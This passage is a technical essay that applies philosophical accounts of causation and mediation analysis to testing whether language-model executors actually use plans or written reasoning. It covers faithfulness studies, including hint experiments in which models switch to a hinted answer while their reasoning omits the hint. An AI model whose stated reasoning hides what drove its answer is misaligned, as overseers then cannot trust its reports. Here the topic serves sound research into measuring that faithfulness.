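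One possible repair is to describe the effect in more detail. Without Suzy, the bottle would have shattered slightly later and in a different way, so perhaps this particular shattering did depend on her. Lewis did not accept this as a general policy because it counts too many things as causes. A large dinner can slow a poison and so change the time and manner of a death, but we wouldn't normally call the dinner a cause. The same problem would arise if a researcher replaced a pass-or-fail score with the complete record of a run. Adding a blank line to the plan could change that record, but this would be little evidence that the executor was carrying out the plan's steps.

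In 1986 Lewis cautiously proposed another repair, which he called quasi-dependence. If Suzy throws in exactly the same way but Billy is absent, the shattering depends on her throw. The process from her throw to the shattering is the same in both cases, so we can count her throw as a cause in the original case too. A researcher can run a similar test on an executor by removing its own solution and seeing whether success then depends on the plan. To conclude that the plan also caused success in the original run, the researcher would have to check that the executor used the plan in the same way in both runs.

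### Trumping, and causation as influence

Jonathan Schaffer described another kind of case in *Trumping Preemption* (2000). He imagined a law of nature by which the first spell cast on a given day determines the enchantment at midnight. If two wizards cast the same spell on the same day, the first casting causes the enchantment, although nothing interrupts the second. Lewis adopted a military version in *Causation As Influence* (2000). A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers advance. They hear both orders but advance on the major's, because they obey the senior officer.

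Quasi-dependence wrongly counts the sergeant's order as a cause here. The order reaches the soldiers just as it would have if the major had been silent, and in that case they would have advanced because of it.

A plan can be in either officer's position when it includes a step the agent would take by habit. Suppose an agent usually runs all the tests after an edit, and its plan includes the same step. If the agent gives its plan priority over its habits, the plan is like the major's order and the habit is like the sergeant's. If its habits take priority, the roles are reversed. Deleting the step from the plan can't distinguish the two cases, because in both the agent still runs the tests by habit.

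The researcher could distinguish them by changing the step to "run only the tests for the edited file". An agent that gives priority to the plan would run only those tests, while one that gives priority to habit would still run every test. The difference might not affect the success rate, so the researcher would have to record which tests the agent ran. This change also puts the plan in conflict with the agent's habits, and the agent might treat the plan differently when they agree.

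Lewis's later theory uses the same kind of comparison. One event influences another if a substantial range of small changes to the first would have changed whether, when or how the second occurred. A cause is connected to its effect by a chain of influence. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, or thrown a little sooner, the shattering would have been different, but similar changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference. Changing the major's order would have changed what the soldiers did, while changing the sergeant's would not.

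The theory depends on which alterations count as small. If Billy had thrown early enough, his rock would have arrived first, so his throw has some influence too. Lewis has to treat that alteration as too distant to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this requires some measure of distance.

Lewis's influence theory also brings back the problem of counting too many things as causes. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences when and how the forest burns, but intuitively it did not cause the fire. Similarly, an executor that reads a long plan and then ignores it may finish later because of the reading. Lewis's theory would count the plan as a cause of the success because it influenced when the success occurred.

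In *Causation, influence, and effluence*, Schaffer argues that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. One of his examples is pressing a button to electrocute someone. Pressing a button slightly harder or more softly usually has the same result, so the press could be a cause without influence. A plan could work the same way if its presence made the executor more careful, whatever its steps were. Removing the plan would then lower the success rate, but rewriting it would have no effect.

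Noordhof's *In defence of influence?* replies that Schaffer's discussion is flawed in important places. Jovanović's *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation* (2025) considers a case by Hall a stronger objection than Schaffer's, because it lacks the stepwise pattern of influence that would let Lewis's theory give the right answer. Philosophers also dispute whether trumping is a kind of preemption, and Hitchcock's *Trumping and contrastive causation* (2011) finds little reason to think it is.

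### Halpern's definition, condition by condition

Most current work on these problems uses structural equations. Each variable in a model stands for something that might or might not happen, and each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. Factors outside the model fix the starting values. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with the chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

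Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses such models to define an actual cause, meaning a cause of a particular event rather than a general tendency. The cause can be the value of one variable or the values of several together. It must meet three conditions:

- AC1: the cause and the effect both actually occurred.
- AC2: there are different values for the variables in the cause such that the effect would not have occurred if they had taken those values while some set of other variables, which may be empty, kept the values they actually had.
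- AC3: the cause is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions. This rules out irrelevant additions, such as a sneeze by someone who starts a fire by dropping a lit cigarette.

If the set in AC2 is empty, the condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause counts as a cause. AC2 handles preemption by holding a variable at its actual value. In the bottle example, Billy's rock did not hit. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that Suzy did not throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because without it Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle, whichever facts we hold fixed.

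The definition that Halpern and Pearl published in 2001 also allowed other variables to take values they didn't actually have, so it needed another condition to prevent Billy's throw from counting as a cause. This condition required the effect to occur under the imagined changes whenever the supposed cause was present, even if variables on the route from cause to effect were returned to their actual values.

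Mark Hopkins and Pearl found that the 2001 definition was still too permissive. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second doesn't shoot, and a third shoots a prisoner dead. The 2001 definition makes loading the unused gun a cause of the death, because it allows us to suppose that the second man shot and the third did not. Halpern and Pearl tightened the additional condition in 2005. Halpern's 2015 version doesn't need that condition because it allows variables to be held fixed only at their actual values.

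To apply the definition to an executor, we need five variables, each equal to 1 or 0:

- *P* is 1 if the executor receives a valid plan.
- *A* is 1 if its own solution would work. This is the *s* of the earlier functions, and its average over all tasks is the unaided success rate *a*.
- *R* is 1 if the plan route reaches the goal.
- *O* is 1 if the executor's own route reaches the goal.
- *Y* is 1 if the executor succeeds, so *Y* = *R* or *O*.

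For the follower with a backup, *R* = *P* and *O* = *A* ∧ ¬*R*. On an easy task with a plan, *P* and *A* are both 1, so *R* = 1, *O* = 0 and *Y* = 1. AC1 holds because the executor received the plan and succeeded. AC2 holds because setting *P* to 0 while holding *O* at its actual value of 0 makes both *R* and *Y* 0. AC3 holds because the cause is a single variable. The plan is therefore a cause of the success. The equations are Halpern's for the bottle, with the plan in place of Suzy's throw and the executor's ability in place of Billy's.

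For the executor that ignores its plan, *R* is always 0 and *O* = *A*, so *Y* = *A*. *P* appears in none of these equations, so *Y* does not depend on *P*, whichever variables we hold fixed.

The parallel executor has *R* = *P* and *O* = *A*, and on an easy task both routes reach the goal. Setting *P* to 0 doesn't change the outcome as long as *O* is 1, and the modified definition doesn't allow us to set *O* to 0 because its actual value was 1. Setting both *P* and *A* to 0 makes the executor fail, so under this definition the plan and the executor's ability are jointly the cause, and each is only part of it. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, each is a cause by itself because we can suppose that the other was absent. Halpern shows the same difference for a forest fire that a lightning strike and an arsonist's match were each enough to start.

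For the executor that tries its own solution first and opens the plan only if that fails, *O* = *A* and *R* = (*P* and not *O*). On an easy task, its own solution preempts the plan.

| Executor | Plan route | Own route | Is the plan a cause of success on an easy task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it, no backup | *R* = *P* | *O* = 0 | Yes, by the but-for test |
| Follows it, with a backup | *R* = *P* | *O* = *A* and not *R* | Yes, with *O* held at 0 |
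| Runs plan and own solution in parallel | *R* = *P* | *O* = *A* | Only part of a cause |
| Tries its own solution first | *R* = *P* and not *O* | *O* = *A* | No |
| Ignores the plan | *R* = 0 | *O* = *A* | No |

### Why success rates can't settle the matter

Substituting the equations for *R* and *O* into *Y* = *R* or *O* gives *Y* = *P* or *A* for three of the executors: the follower with a backup, the parallel executor and the one that tries its own solution first. The executor that ignores its plan has *Y* = *A*. On an easy task *A* = 1, so all four succeed whether or not they have a valid plan. Yet a valid plan is a cause of success for the follower with a backup, part of a cause for the parallel executor, and not a cause for the other two. So on easy tasks, success rates under plan perturbation can't distinguish a plan that preempted the executor's own solution from one that the executor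 disregarded.

Walkingshaw and Erwig (2011), in *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation*, illustrate the general point with software they wrote for analysing causes. In their example, a private charges if a general or a major orders it, and both do. In the first model, either order can start the charge directly, and the software reports each order as a sufficient cause. In the second, the general's order prevents the major's from taking effect, and the software reports only the general's order as a cause. Both models give the same outcome for each of the four possible combinations of orders.

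Hard tasks, where *A* = 0, distinguish only the executor that ignores its plan, because the other three all succeed with the plan and fail without it.

To go further, a researcher has to observe the two routes or block one of them. In the model, the results on an easy task would be:

| Executor | Routes that reach the goal in a normal run with the plan | Success with own route blocked (with plan / without) |
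|---|---|---|
| Follows it, with a backup | Plan only | 1 / 0 |
| Runs plan and own solution in parallel | Both | 1 / 0 |
| Tries its own solution first | Own only | 1 / 0 |
| Ignores the plan | Own only | 0 / 0 |

Forcing *O* to 0 blocks the executor's own route, which makes success depend on the plan in the first three executors. This test shows whether an executor can use its plan, but not whether it did so in the normal run. Observing the normal run distinguishes the first two executors from each other and from the last two, but it can't distinguish the third from the fourth. The blocking test can, so the two kinds of evidence together distinguish all four.

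This works in the model because *R* and *O* are separate variables. In a real executor, each has to correspond to something the researcher can identify, such as an edit that appears in the plan and another that only the executor's own solution would include. If the plan and that solution prescribe the same edit, observing it doesn't show which route produced it.

### The choice of variables

Halpern's definition can give different answers for the same executor, depending on which causal model we use to describe it. For example, if we describe the follower with a backup using only *P*, *A* and *Y*, its equation is *Y* = *P* or *A*. This model has no own-route variable to hold fixed, so the plan becomes only part of a cause.

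Adding variables can also turn part of a cause into a cause by itself. Halpern does this for the forest fire by adding a variable for whether the match burned the forest without lightning. Its actual value is 0, and if we hold it at 0, the fire depends on the lightning. The lightning then becomes a cause by itself, and the match is no longer even part of one. Similarly, if we add a variable to the parallel executor example that is 1 only when the executor's own solution works and there is no plan, the plan becomes a cause by itself.

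Halpern considers this a feature of the definition, because the variables in a model show which aspects of an event we care about. That is reasonable for an investigator who only wants to know whether lightning was a cause. It is less helpful to a researcher who wants to know which kind of executor she has, since she can't find out by choosing variables. Here *O* should stand for something she could find in the record of the run, such as the executor's own edit. The variable added to the parallel executor doesn't meet that standard, since it is 0 only because a plan was present, even though the executor's own solution ran and worked.

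The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several general rules that philosophers have proposed for choosing a causal model. One is that adding variables should not overturn the answer. Another, from Christopher Hitchcock, is that a model should include enough variables to capture the essential structure of the situation. This rule would be circular in a theory meant to define causation without using causal ideas, because the essential structure is presumably causal. That isn't a problem for an experimenter, who can investigate the structure without trying to define causation.

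Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on the range of values a variable can take. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, then under Halpern's definition her dose is the cause and Jane's has no role. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, Jane's dose becomes part of the cause, even though both women did the same things. Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's role shouldn't depend on what Julie might have done. He argues that we should regard a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was. By that standard, a null result on easy tasks would not justify the claim that the executor's own solution had preempted the plan.

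### The same equations, different verdicts

A more serious objection is that two situations can have the same equations while most people judge their causes differently. In one standard example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has changed his mind and added no poison. Survival requires only that the antidote is present or the poison is absent. Both conditions hold, so the equations match those for two rocks that hit a window together. Yet few people would call the antidote a cause of the person's survival.

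Plans often include precautions of this kind. Suppose a plan has an agent copy a database before changing it, and the change then goes smoothly. The task succeeds if there is a copy or if nothing goes wrong, which has the same form as the parallel executor's *Y* = *R* or *O*. Making the copy is a cause of the success under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, and part of a cause under the modified definition. Even calling it part of a cause seems too strong, because the copy wasn't needed.

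Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded from such problems that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations." He proposed adding information about what is normal. In a later version, developed with Hitchcock, a contingency counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Poisoning someone's coffee is not normal, so we ignore the contingency in which the coffee is poisoned and the antidote matters.

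Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer doubt that any single notion of normality could do this job. What is statistically common, for instance, may differ from what is morally expected. They argue that the troublesome pairs usually arise because one of the models is poor, either leaving out variables or including possibilities that nobody takes seriously. A better model of the coffee case could include whether the antidote neutralised any poison. In the database example, the researcher could record whether the agent ever used the copy.

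Considering normality could also undermine the conclusion that the plan is a cause in the follower with a backup. Hall describes an engineer who flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If we use separate variables for the two tracks, we can hold fixed that the train did not take the left one. Without the flip, it would then have taken neither track, so the flip counts as a cause of the arrival. Halpern avoids this result by appealing to normality, because it is abnormal for a train not to take the track the switch sends it down.

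On an easy task, the follower with a backup has the same structure as the railway. It succeeds by following the plan, and without the plan it would succeed by using its own solution. To count the plan as a cause, we had to imagine an executor that had no plan and could solve the task, yet did not. This seems as abnormal as a train that takes neither track, so a rule strict enough to exclude the switch would seem to exclude the plan too. A defender could say that executors fail to use their abilities more often than trains take neither track, but whether the plan is a cause would then depend on what we judge to be normal for executors.

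Some philosophers would accept that the plan isn't a cause of the success. Northcott (2021), in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, argues that we can keep a simple counterfactual theory if we specify what each cause is compared with, even though the theory is counterintuitive in some cases of preemption. On such a view, having the plan rather than no plan makes no difference to whether the executor succeeds on an easy task. Hall instead treats dependence and production as two concepts of causation.

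Chance complicates all of these definitions. Lewis's 1973 theory and most work with structural equations assume that the same starting conditions always lead to the same result, but language models usually generate text partly at random. Lewis later allowed an effect to depend on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. But an event can raise the chance of an effect without causing it. Billy's throw makes the bottle more likely to shatter even when Suzy's rock gets there first. Similarly, if an executor tries its own solution first and keeps a plan in reserve, the plan makes success more likely but is not a cause in the runs where the executor's solution works. A success rate averages over those runs and the ones where the executor falls back on the plan.

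The railway case is much less disputed if we ask what caused the train's route instead of its arrival, since nobody doubts that the switch determined which track the train took. Similarly, in the follower with a backup, *R* depends on *P* by the ordinary but-for test, and we don't need to hold anything fixed or decide what is normal. The steps can therefore depend on the plan even when success does not, unless the plan prescribes the steps the executor would have taken by habit.

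## Direct effects and effects through the plan

Causal mediation analysis can measure how much of a task statement's effect goes through the plan and how much goes through the executor's own solution. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate, for example, how much of quitting smoking's effect on heart attacks does not go through high blood pressure.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

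Let *X* be 1 if the researcher shows the task statement and 0 if she withholds it. Let *M*, for mediator, be 1 if the plan fits the task and 0 if it doesn't. (*M* replaces *P* in the earlier graph.) Let *Y* be 1 if the executor succeeds and 0 if it fails. *M*(*x*) is the plan the planner produces when *X* = *x*. *Y*(*x*, *m*) is the outcome when the researcher sets *X* to *x* and *M* to *m*. E is the average over tasks and repeated runs.

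- The total effect, TE = E[*Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))], compares showing the statement to both planner and executor with showing it to neither.
- The controlled direct effect, CDE(*m*) = E[*Y*(1, *m*) − *Y*(0, *m*)], compares showing the statement to the executor with withholding it, while the plan stays at a value the researcher chose.
- The natural direct effect, NDE = E[*Y*(1, *M*(0)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))], makes the same comparison with the plan that the planner would write without the statement.
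- The natural indirect effect, NIE = E[*Y*(0, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))], withholds the statement from the executor throughout and changes only the plan, to the one the planner writes from the statement.

James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992, but they called it the pure direct effect. As *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts, Pearl kept their definition in 2001 and changed the name. Robins and Greenland also defined a total indirect effect, TIE = E[*Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(1, *M*(0))], which changes the plan while the executor can see the statement. Its counterpart is the total direct effect, TDE = E[*Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(1))]. An effect is "pure" if the other route is closed during the measurement and "total" if the other route is open. The total effect is the sum of one of each:

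TE = NDE + TIE = TDE + NIE.

Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) shows why the controlled and natural direct effects can differ. A drug causes headaches, so patients who take it also take aspirin. Suppose one patient takes aspirin only when she is on the drug, and the drug works for her only in combination with aspirin. Its natural direct effect on her is zero, because this effect is calculated with aspirin held at the level she would take without the drug, which is none. But if a doctor gives her aspirin whether or not she takes the drug, the drug has an effect, so its controlled direct effect at that level of aspirin is not zero.

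### What medicine has to assume

Medical researchers can estimate a controlled direct effect by randomising both the drug and the aspirin. Natural effects are harder to estimate, because *Y*(1, *M*(0)) is the outcome for a patient who takes the drug and the amount of aspirin she would have taken without it. No one can observe that amount once she has taken the drug. Robins and Greenland pointed out that an experiment to measure natural effects would require testing the same people twice. Pearl (2014) writes in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* that researchers then abandoned natural effects for nine years.

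They returned to them after Pearl worked out which assumptions would make the effects estimable. In the version that relies only on adjusting for background variables, the researcher has to measure enough of them to account for three kinds of misleading association:

- between the mediator and the outcome, using only variables that the treatment does not affect
- between the treatment and the mediator
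- between the treatment and mediator together and the outcome.

The third condition is enough for the controlled direct effect, and the second and third are enough for the total effect. Natural effects need all three. Randomising the treatment and the mediator satisfies the last two conditions but not the first, which requires *Y*(*x*, *m*) to be independent of *M*(*x*′) within each group of similar patients. This condition connects what a patient would do under one treatment with how she would fare under another, and no experiment can guarantee it. It can fail if the treatment causes something that affects both the mediator and the outcome, as *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) explains. For instance, the drug might make patients drowsy, which might affect both how much aspirin they take and how well they recover.

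Most of these difficulties disappear when the experimenter can write any plan into the prompt. She runs the planner with and without the statement, saves both plans, and gives either one to an executor that can or can't see the statement. She can then observe *Y*(1, *M*(0)) directly by giving the plan written without the statement to an executor that sees it. She sets *X* and *M* herself, so no hidden common cause can link them to the outcome, and she can restart the executor from the same state as often as she likes. Didelez et al. (2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, redefined natural effects without counterfactuals, as a special case of treatments given in sequence. With a separate planner and executor, the treatments are literally given in sequence, since the experimenter first decides whether the planner sees the statement and then whether the executor does.

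The researcher must still assume that the plan is the only thing the planner passes on. If the planner also edited a file or left notes that the executor can read, these play the same role as the drowsiness. She must also assume that a plan she pastes in affects the executor as it would have if it had arrived normally. Finally, she has to decide what *M*(0) is, because a planner with no task might write nothing, ask for a task or offer general advice. In practice, researchers often use a corrupted plan instead, and a null result applies only to that comparison.

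### An easy task, worked through

Let *D* be 1 if the executor finds its own solution. On an easy task it does so whenever it can see the statement, so *D* = *X*. The planner needs the statement too, so *M*(1) = 1 and *M*(0) = 0. For the follower with a backup, *Y* = *M* or *D*. It succeeds if it has the statement, the plan or both, and fails only if it has neither. The total effect of the statement is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, and it splits in two ways:

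- NDE + TIE = [*Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0)] + [*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(1, 0)] = 1 + 0
- TDE + NIE = [*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1)] + [*Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0)] = 0 + 1

Both splits are correct, although none of the effect goes through the plan in the first and all of it does in the second. The controlled direct effect varies just as much, from 1 with a useless plan to 0 with a good one.

Corrupting the plan while the executor can see the task statement measures the total indirect effect, which is 0. Supplying the plan while withholding the task statement measures the natural (pure) indirect effect, which is 1. One test can therefore show no effect when the other shows a full effect.

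The parallel executor and the one that tries its own solution first have the same equation, so they give the same results. The table adds an executor that needs both the statement and the plan. For example, the plan might be "look up the customer named in the request", which is useless without the request.

| Executor, on an easy task | Corrupt the plan, task visible (TIE) | Supply the plan, task withheld (NIE) |
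|---|---|---|
| Ignores the plan | 0 | 0 |
| Has a backup, runs both in parallel, or tries its own solution first | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the plan, no backup | 1 | 1 |
| Needs both statement and plan | 1 | 0 |

Over all hundred tasks, the follower with a backup has a total indirect effect of 1 − *a*, or 0.10, the same as its PNS. Its natural indirect effect is 1 on both easy and hard tasks, whatever the value of *a*.

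### Giving the plan without the task

Withholding the task statement from the executor blocks the statement's direct effect on the outcome, which changing the plan cannot do. Any remaining effect must then go through the plan. Similarly, in Pearl's hiring example, if the law forbids employers to ask about an applicant's gender, and they have no other way to find out, any remaining effect of gender on hiring must go through the applicant's qualifications.

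To run such a test, the researcher gives the planner the whole task and saves its plan. She then removes the statement from the executor's prompt, leaves the tools and starting files as they were, and scores the result against the original task. A run with neither the statement nor the plan is the baseline.

The baseline matters because the environment can reveal the task. A coding agent that finds a failing test in the repository can guess what its user wants. A robot that receives planned waypoints may also have camera images and a written instruction, and removing the instruction leaves the images.

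The plan can also reveal the task. An executor given the plan "edit the settings file so that the login test passes" receives the goal along with the step, and may reach the goal by rewriting a function instead. *D* then depends on *M*, and success shows that the plan conveyed the goal, but not that the executor took the planned steps. The researcher could delete the goals and keep the steps, though this might make the plan harder to carry out. She could also check whether the executor edited the settings file.

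This test shows that the executor can use a plan, but not that it does so when it can see the task. Blocking the executor's own route has the same limitation. Still, a clean positive result rules out the possibility that the executor never uses plans, which corrupting the plan on easy tasks can't do.

### The interaction term

On the easy task, NDE and NIE are both 1, so they add up to 2 although the total effect is only 1. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele accounts for such discrepancies by splitting the total effect into four parts. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* gives the formulas for variables that are either 0 or 1. They use an interaction term, which is the amount by which the plan's effect changes when the executor can see the statement:

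*I* = *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 1) + *Y*(0, 0).

| Part | Formula | Easy task, executor with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect, CDE(0) | *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0) | 1 |
| Reference interaction | *I* × *M*(0) | 0 |
| Mediated interaction | *I* × [*M*(1) − *M*(0)] | −1 |
| Pure indirect effect | [*Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0)] × [*M*(1) − *M*(0)] | 1 |

The first two parts add up to the natural direct effect and the last two to the total indirect effect. For the executor with a backup, the total indirect effect is 0 because an interaction of −1 cancels the plan's full effect of 1. The interaction is negative because the statement alone would have been enough. For the executor that ignores its plan, the total indirect effect is 0 because both parts are 0. Corrupting the plan gives only the sum, so the researcher also needs the runs without the statement to tell the two executors apart.

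The interaction can also be positive. In a hypothetical example from Pearl's 2014 article, a school programme raises the share of students who pass an exam by 46 percentage points and also gets more of them to do their homework. The natural direct effect is 32 points and the natural indirect effect is 3.5 points. The total indirect effect is 46 − 32 = 14 points, so the mediated interaction is 14 − 3.5 = 10.5 points. It is positive because homework helps students more when they are in the programme.

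Pearl describes the 14 points as the part of the effect that is owed to mediation, and the 3.5 points as the part that mediation explains. He calls these the necessary and the sufficient components. Without the extra homework the programme would have lost about 30% of its effect, but the homework alone would have produced less than 8% of it. An executor with a backup has the opposite profile on easy tasks, since its plan is entirely sufficient and not at all necessary. (The same words appear in PN and PS, but those are probabilities for runs that have already succeeded or failed.)

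In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) observe that statistical analyses often treat the mediated interaction as a nuisance, but argue that it can carry important clinical information. In tests of plans, a negative value measures how much the plan and the executor's own solution duplicate each other.

Pearl's natural indirect effect is the pure indirect effect, but some medical papers, including *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*, use the name for the total indirect effect, which is the pure effect plus the mediated interaction. For an executor with a backup, one definition gives 1 and the other gives 0. Research on language models has the same ambiguity.

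### Swapping the reasoning, with the question in view

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to apply mediation analysis to written reasoning. It treated the question as the cause, the chain of thought as the mediator and the answer as the outcome. GPT-4 wrote an altered version of each question, and the researchers discarded the poor versions. For example, one question asked whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the altered version asked about Neptune instead.

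To measure the indirect effect, the team kept the original question and swapped in the chain for the altered one, so the model had to answer a question about Vulcan after reading about Neptune. The direct effect came from keeping the original chain and swapping the question. Both are falls in accuracy, in percentage points:

| | ChatGPT: accuracy / indirect / direct | GPT-4: accuracy / indirect / direct |
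|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 69.2 / 15.3 / 9.1 | 93.5 / 40.0 / 22.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 70.1 / 56.3 / 1.0 | 81.1 / 21.0 / 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 58.8 / 21.1 / 27.4 | 72.5 / 29.1 / 48 |

Paul and colleagues call the indirect figures natural indirect effects. But the original question remained visible to the model, so the figures correspond to the test that corrupts a plan while the task is visible. A model that relies on its reasoning but can also solve the problem from the question alone would score low. A model would also score low, reasonably, if it rejected a passage about Neptune as an answer to a question about Vulcan.

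This affects one of the paper's main conclusions. Across the twelve models, the indirect effect on certain tasks fell as models became more capable, and the researchers infer that smaller models may reason more faithfully. But the effect would also fall if more capable models had better backups. On GSM8K, for example, GPT-4 lost 21 points and ChatGPT lost 56, perhaps because GPT-4 more often solved the problem again from the question. On the other two datasets GPT-4 lost more than ChatGPT, so better backups can't explain all the results.

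For models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, the team supplied reasoning chains written by GPT-4 and called the result a controlled indirect effect. Pearl's framework has no such effect, because holding a variable constant can't block the direct path. The team measured something closer to a total indirect effect with a mediator from outside the model. A researcher who corrupts a plan that the model didn't write measures the same kind of effect.

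Altering a plan can change a model's answer even when the model can still see the task. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) tests CapImagine, a model that answers questions about images after describing in words what it imagines. When a second model rewrote the description to lead to a wrong conclusion and CapImagine completed its answer from there, accuracy fell below random guessing. A model that had merely lost useful text should do no worse than guess, so CapImagine must often have followed the altered text to the wrong answer instead of relying on the task it could still see.

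### Keeping the reasoning, with the hint withheld

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the pure indirect effect instead. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards an option the model hadn't chosen on its own. The hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the option, metadata containing the answer, or a black square next to the option, with worked examples whose right answers were marked the same way. They then selected runs in which the model switched to the hinted option without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. Other researchers have counted such reasoning as unfaithful.

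Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability the model assigns to the hinted option after prompt *x* and chain *c*. The subscript *h* marks a prompt that contains the hint, or the chain the model wrote after seeing the hint.

- NDE = E[*p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)] adds the hint but keeps the chain from the run without it.
- NIE = E[*p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)] leaves out the hint but uses the chain that the model wrote with the hint in view.

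The second formula has the same form as the test that gives an executor its plan without the task. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three smaller models on all three datasets. Which effect was larger depended on the model and the dataset. For Gemma-3-4B, the direct effect was significantly larger on two sets of science questions, while for Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect was larger on one of those sets and on StrategyQA. The direct effect was usually larger with the metadata hint, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares.

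The researchers ran two larger models on two of the datasets. Llama-3.3-70B showed a non-zero indirect effect on both, with every kind of hint. Qwen-3-32B showed one on StrategyQA with the professor's hint, but its indirect effect with the metadata hint was negative on both datasets. The reasoning it wrote after seeing the metadata made the hinted answer less likely once the metadata was removed. Perhaps the reasoning favoured another option and the metadata overrode it.

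Comparisons between hints need some caution because the hints worked on different numbers of questions. On one set of 2,376 science questions, Gemma switched to the hinted option 2,282 times with the metadata hint and 69 times with the black squares hint.

Another test in the study replaces the whole chain with three dots but leaves the hint in view. With the metadata hint, this changed Llama-3.3-70B's answer in 1 of 659 cases across the two datasets. With the professor's hint on StrategyQA, it changed Gemma's answer in none of 83. Yet both models showed an indirect effect in the same settings when the hint was absent. This is the pattern in the second row of the table of executors, where one test shows no effect and the other does. The match isn't perfect, because the dots test counts changed answers, while the mediation analysis can detect changes in probability too small to alter an answer.

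Zaman and Srivastava conclude that reasoning can transmit a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Their evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that the reasoning transmitted the influence in the original run, where the hint was also present and may have been enough by itself. It also doesn't show that the steps before the conclusion affected the answer. A chain of thought often states its conclusion before the model gives its final answer, and the model can copy B from "so the answer is B" without using the earlier steps. A plan that includes the expected output would cause the same problem.

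Mediation analysis separates routes by what the model reads, but the routes may not be separate inside the model. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity when they answered directly and after writing out their reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder to break this activity down into features that often correspond to concepts. Deleting the features active in both conditions made the original answer less likely in each. Deleting the same number of other active features had much less effect.

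The study covers only questions on which the direct and reasoned answers agree, so removing the reasoning doesn't change the answer. Wang and colleagues take the dependence on shared features as evidence that the reasoning is faithful, but some of those features may simply represent the answer, which the model needs in both conditions whether or not it used the reasoning. The worked example's division between *M* and *D* therefore describes what the researcher controls, and a network may use many of the same components for both.

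### Rewriting the later steps or keeping them

A chain of reasoning or a plan has many steps, and a researcher who alters one has to decide what to do with the rest. Suppose a model's reasoning reads: "Tickets cost £8 each. Four cost £32. With the £3 fee, the total is £35." The researcher changes the first price to £9. She can then run three different experiments:

| First step | Later steps | Effect of the first step that this measures | Answer from a model that relies only on the text |
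|---|---|---|---|
| Altered (£9) | The model writes them afresh | Total effect | £39 |
| Altered (£9) | Original (£32, £35) | Direct effect, with the later steps held fixed | £35 |
| Original (£8) | Those written after the alteration (£36, £39) | Effect through the later steps | £39 |

The two experiments can give null results for different reasons. The first gives a null result if the model goes back to the question, where the price is £8, and corrects itself. The second gives a null result even if the model takes every answer from its written reasoning, because the later steps already contain the original total.

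Project Ariadne uses only the first design. Khanzadeh altered the opening step of a GPT-4o agent's reasoning so that the change had the most opportunity to affect later steps. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases, 96% of science cases and 20% of maths cases.

The opening step therefore had little total effect on factual answers. But the agent often corrected it, so the answers may still have depended on the steps that followed. Khanzadeh reports that, on general knowledge, answers were more similar when traces were longer, and he suggests that longer traces give the model more chances to correct itself. To test this, a researcher could keep the false opening and make every later step consistent with it, so that the model could correct the error only in its answer.

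Agents may be able to restore a familiar fact more easily than a calculation, which would explain the contrast with maths, but the numbers are unreliable. The paper describes a set of 500 queries but bases its overall rate on 30 traces. The three percentages can't all come from those 30 traces, because groups with rates that round to 92%, 96% and 20% must contain at least 40 traces in total.

A researcher who corrupts one step of a plan usually keeps the other steps and lets the executor choose its actions afresh. As in the ticket example, a null result can then arise in two ways. The remaining steps may contain the information lost from the corrupted one, or the executor may detect the error while acting and repair it. The researcher can rule out the first explanation by having the planner rewrite the later steps to agree with the error, and the executor's actions may show whether it made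 a repair.

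## Task success and the path taken: two studies of plans

Removing a plan can change how an executor solves a task even when its success rate stays the same. To detect such a change, a researcher has to record the executor's actions as well as its success.

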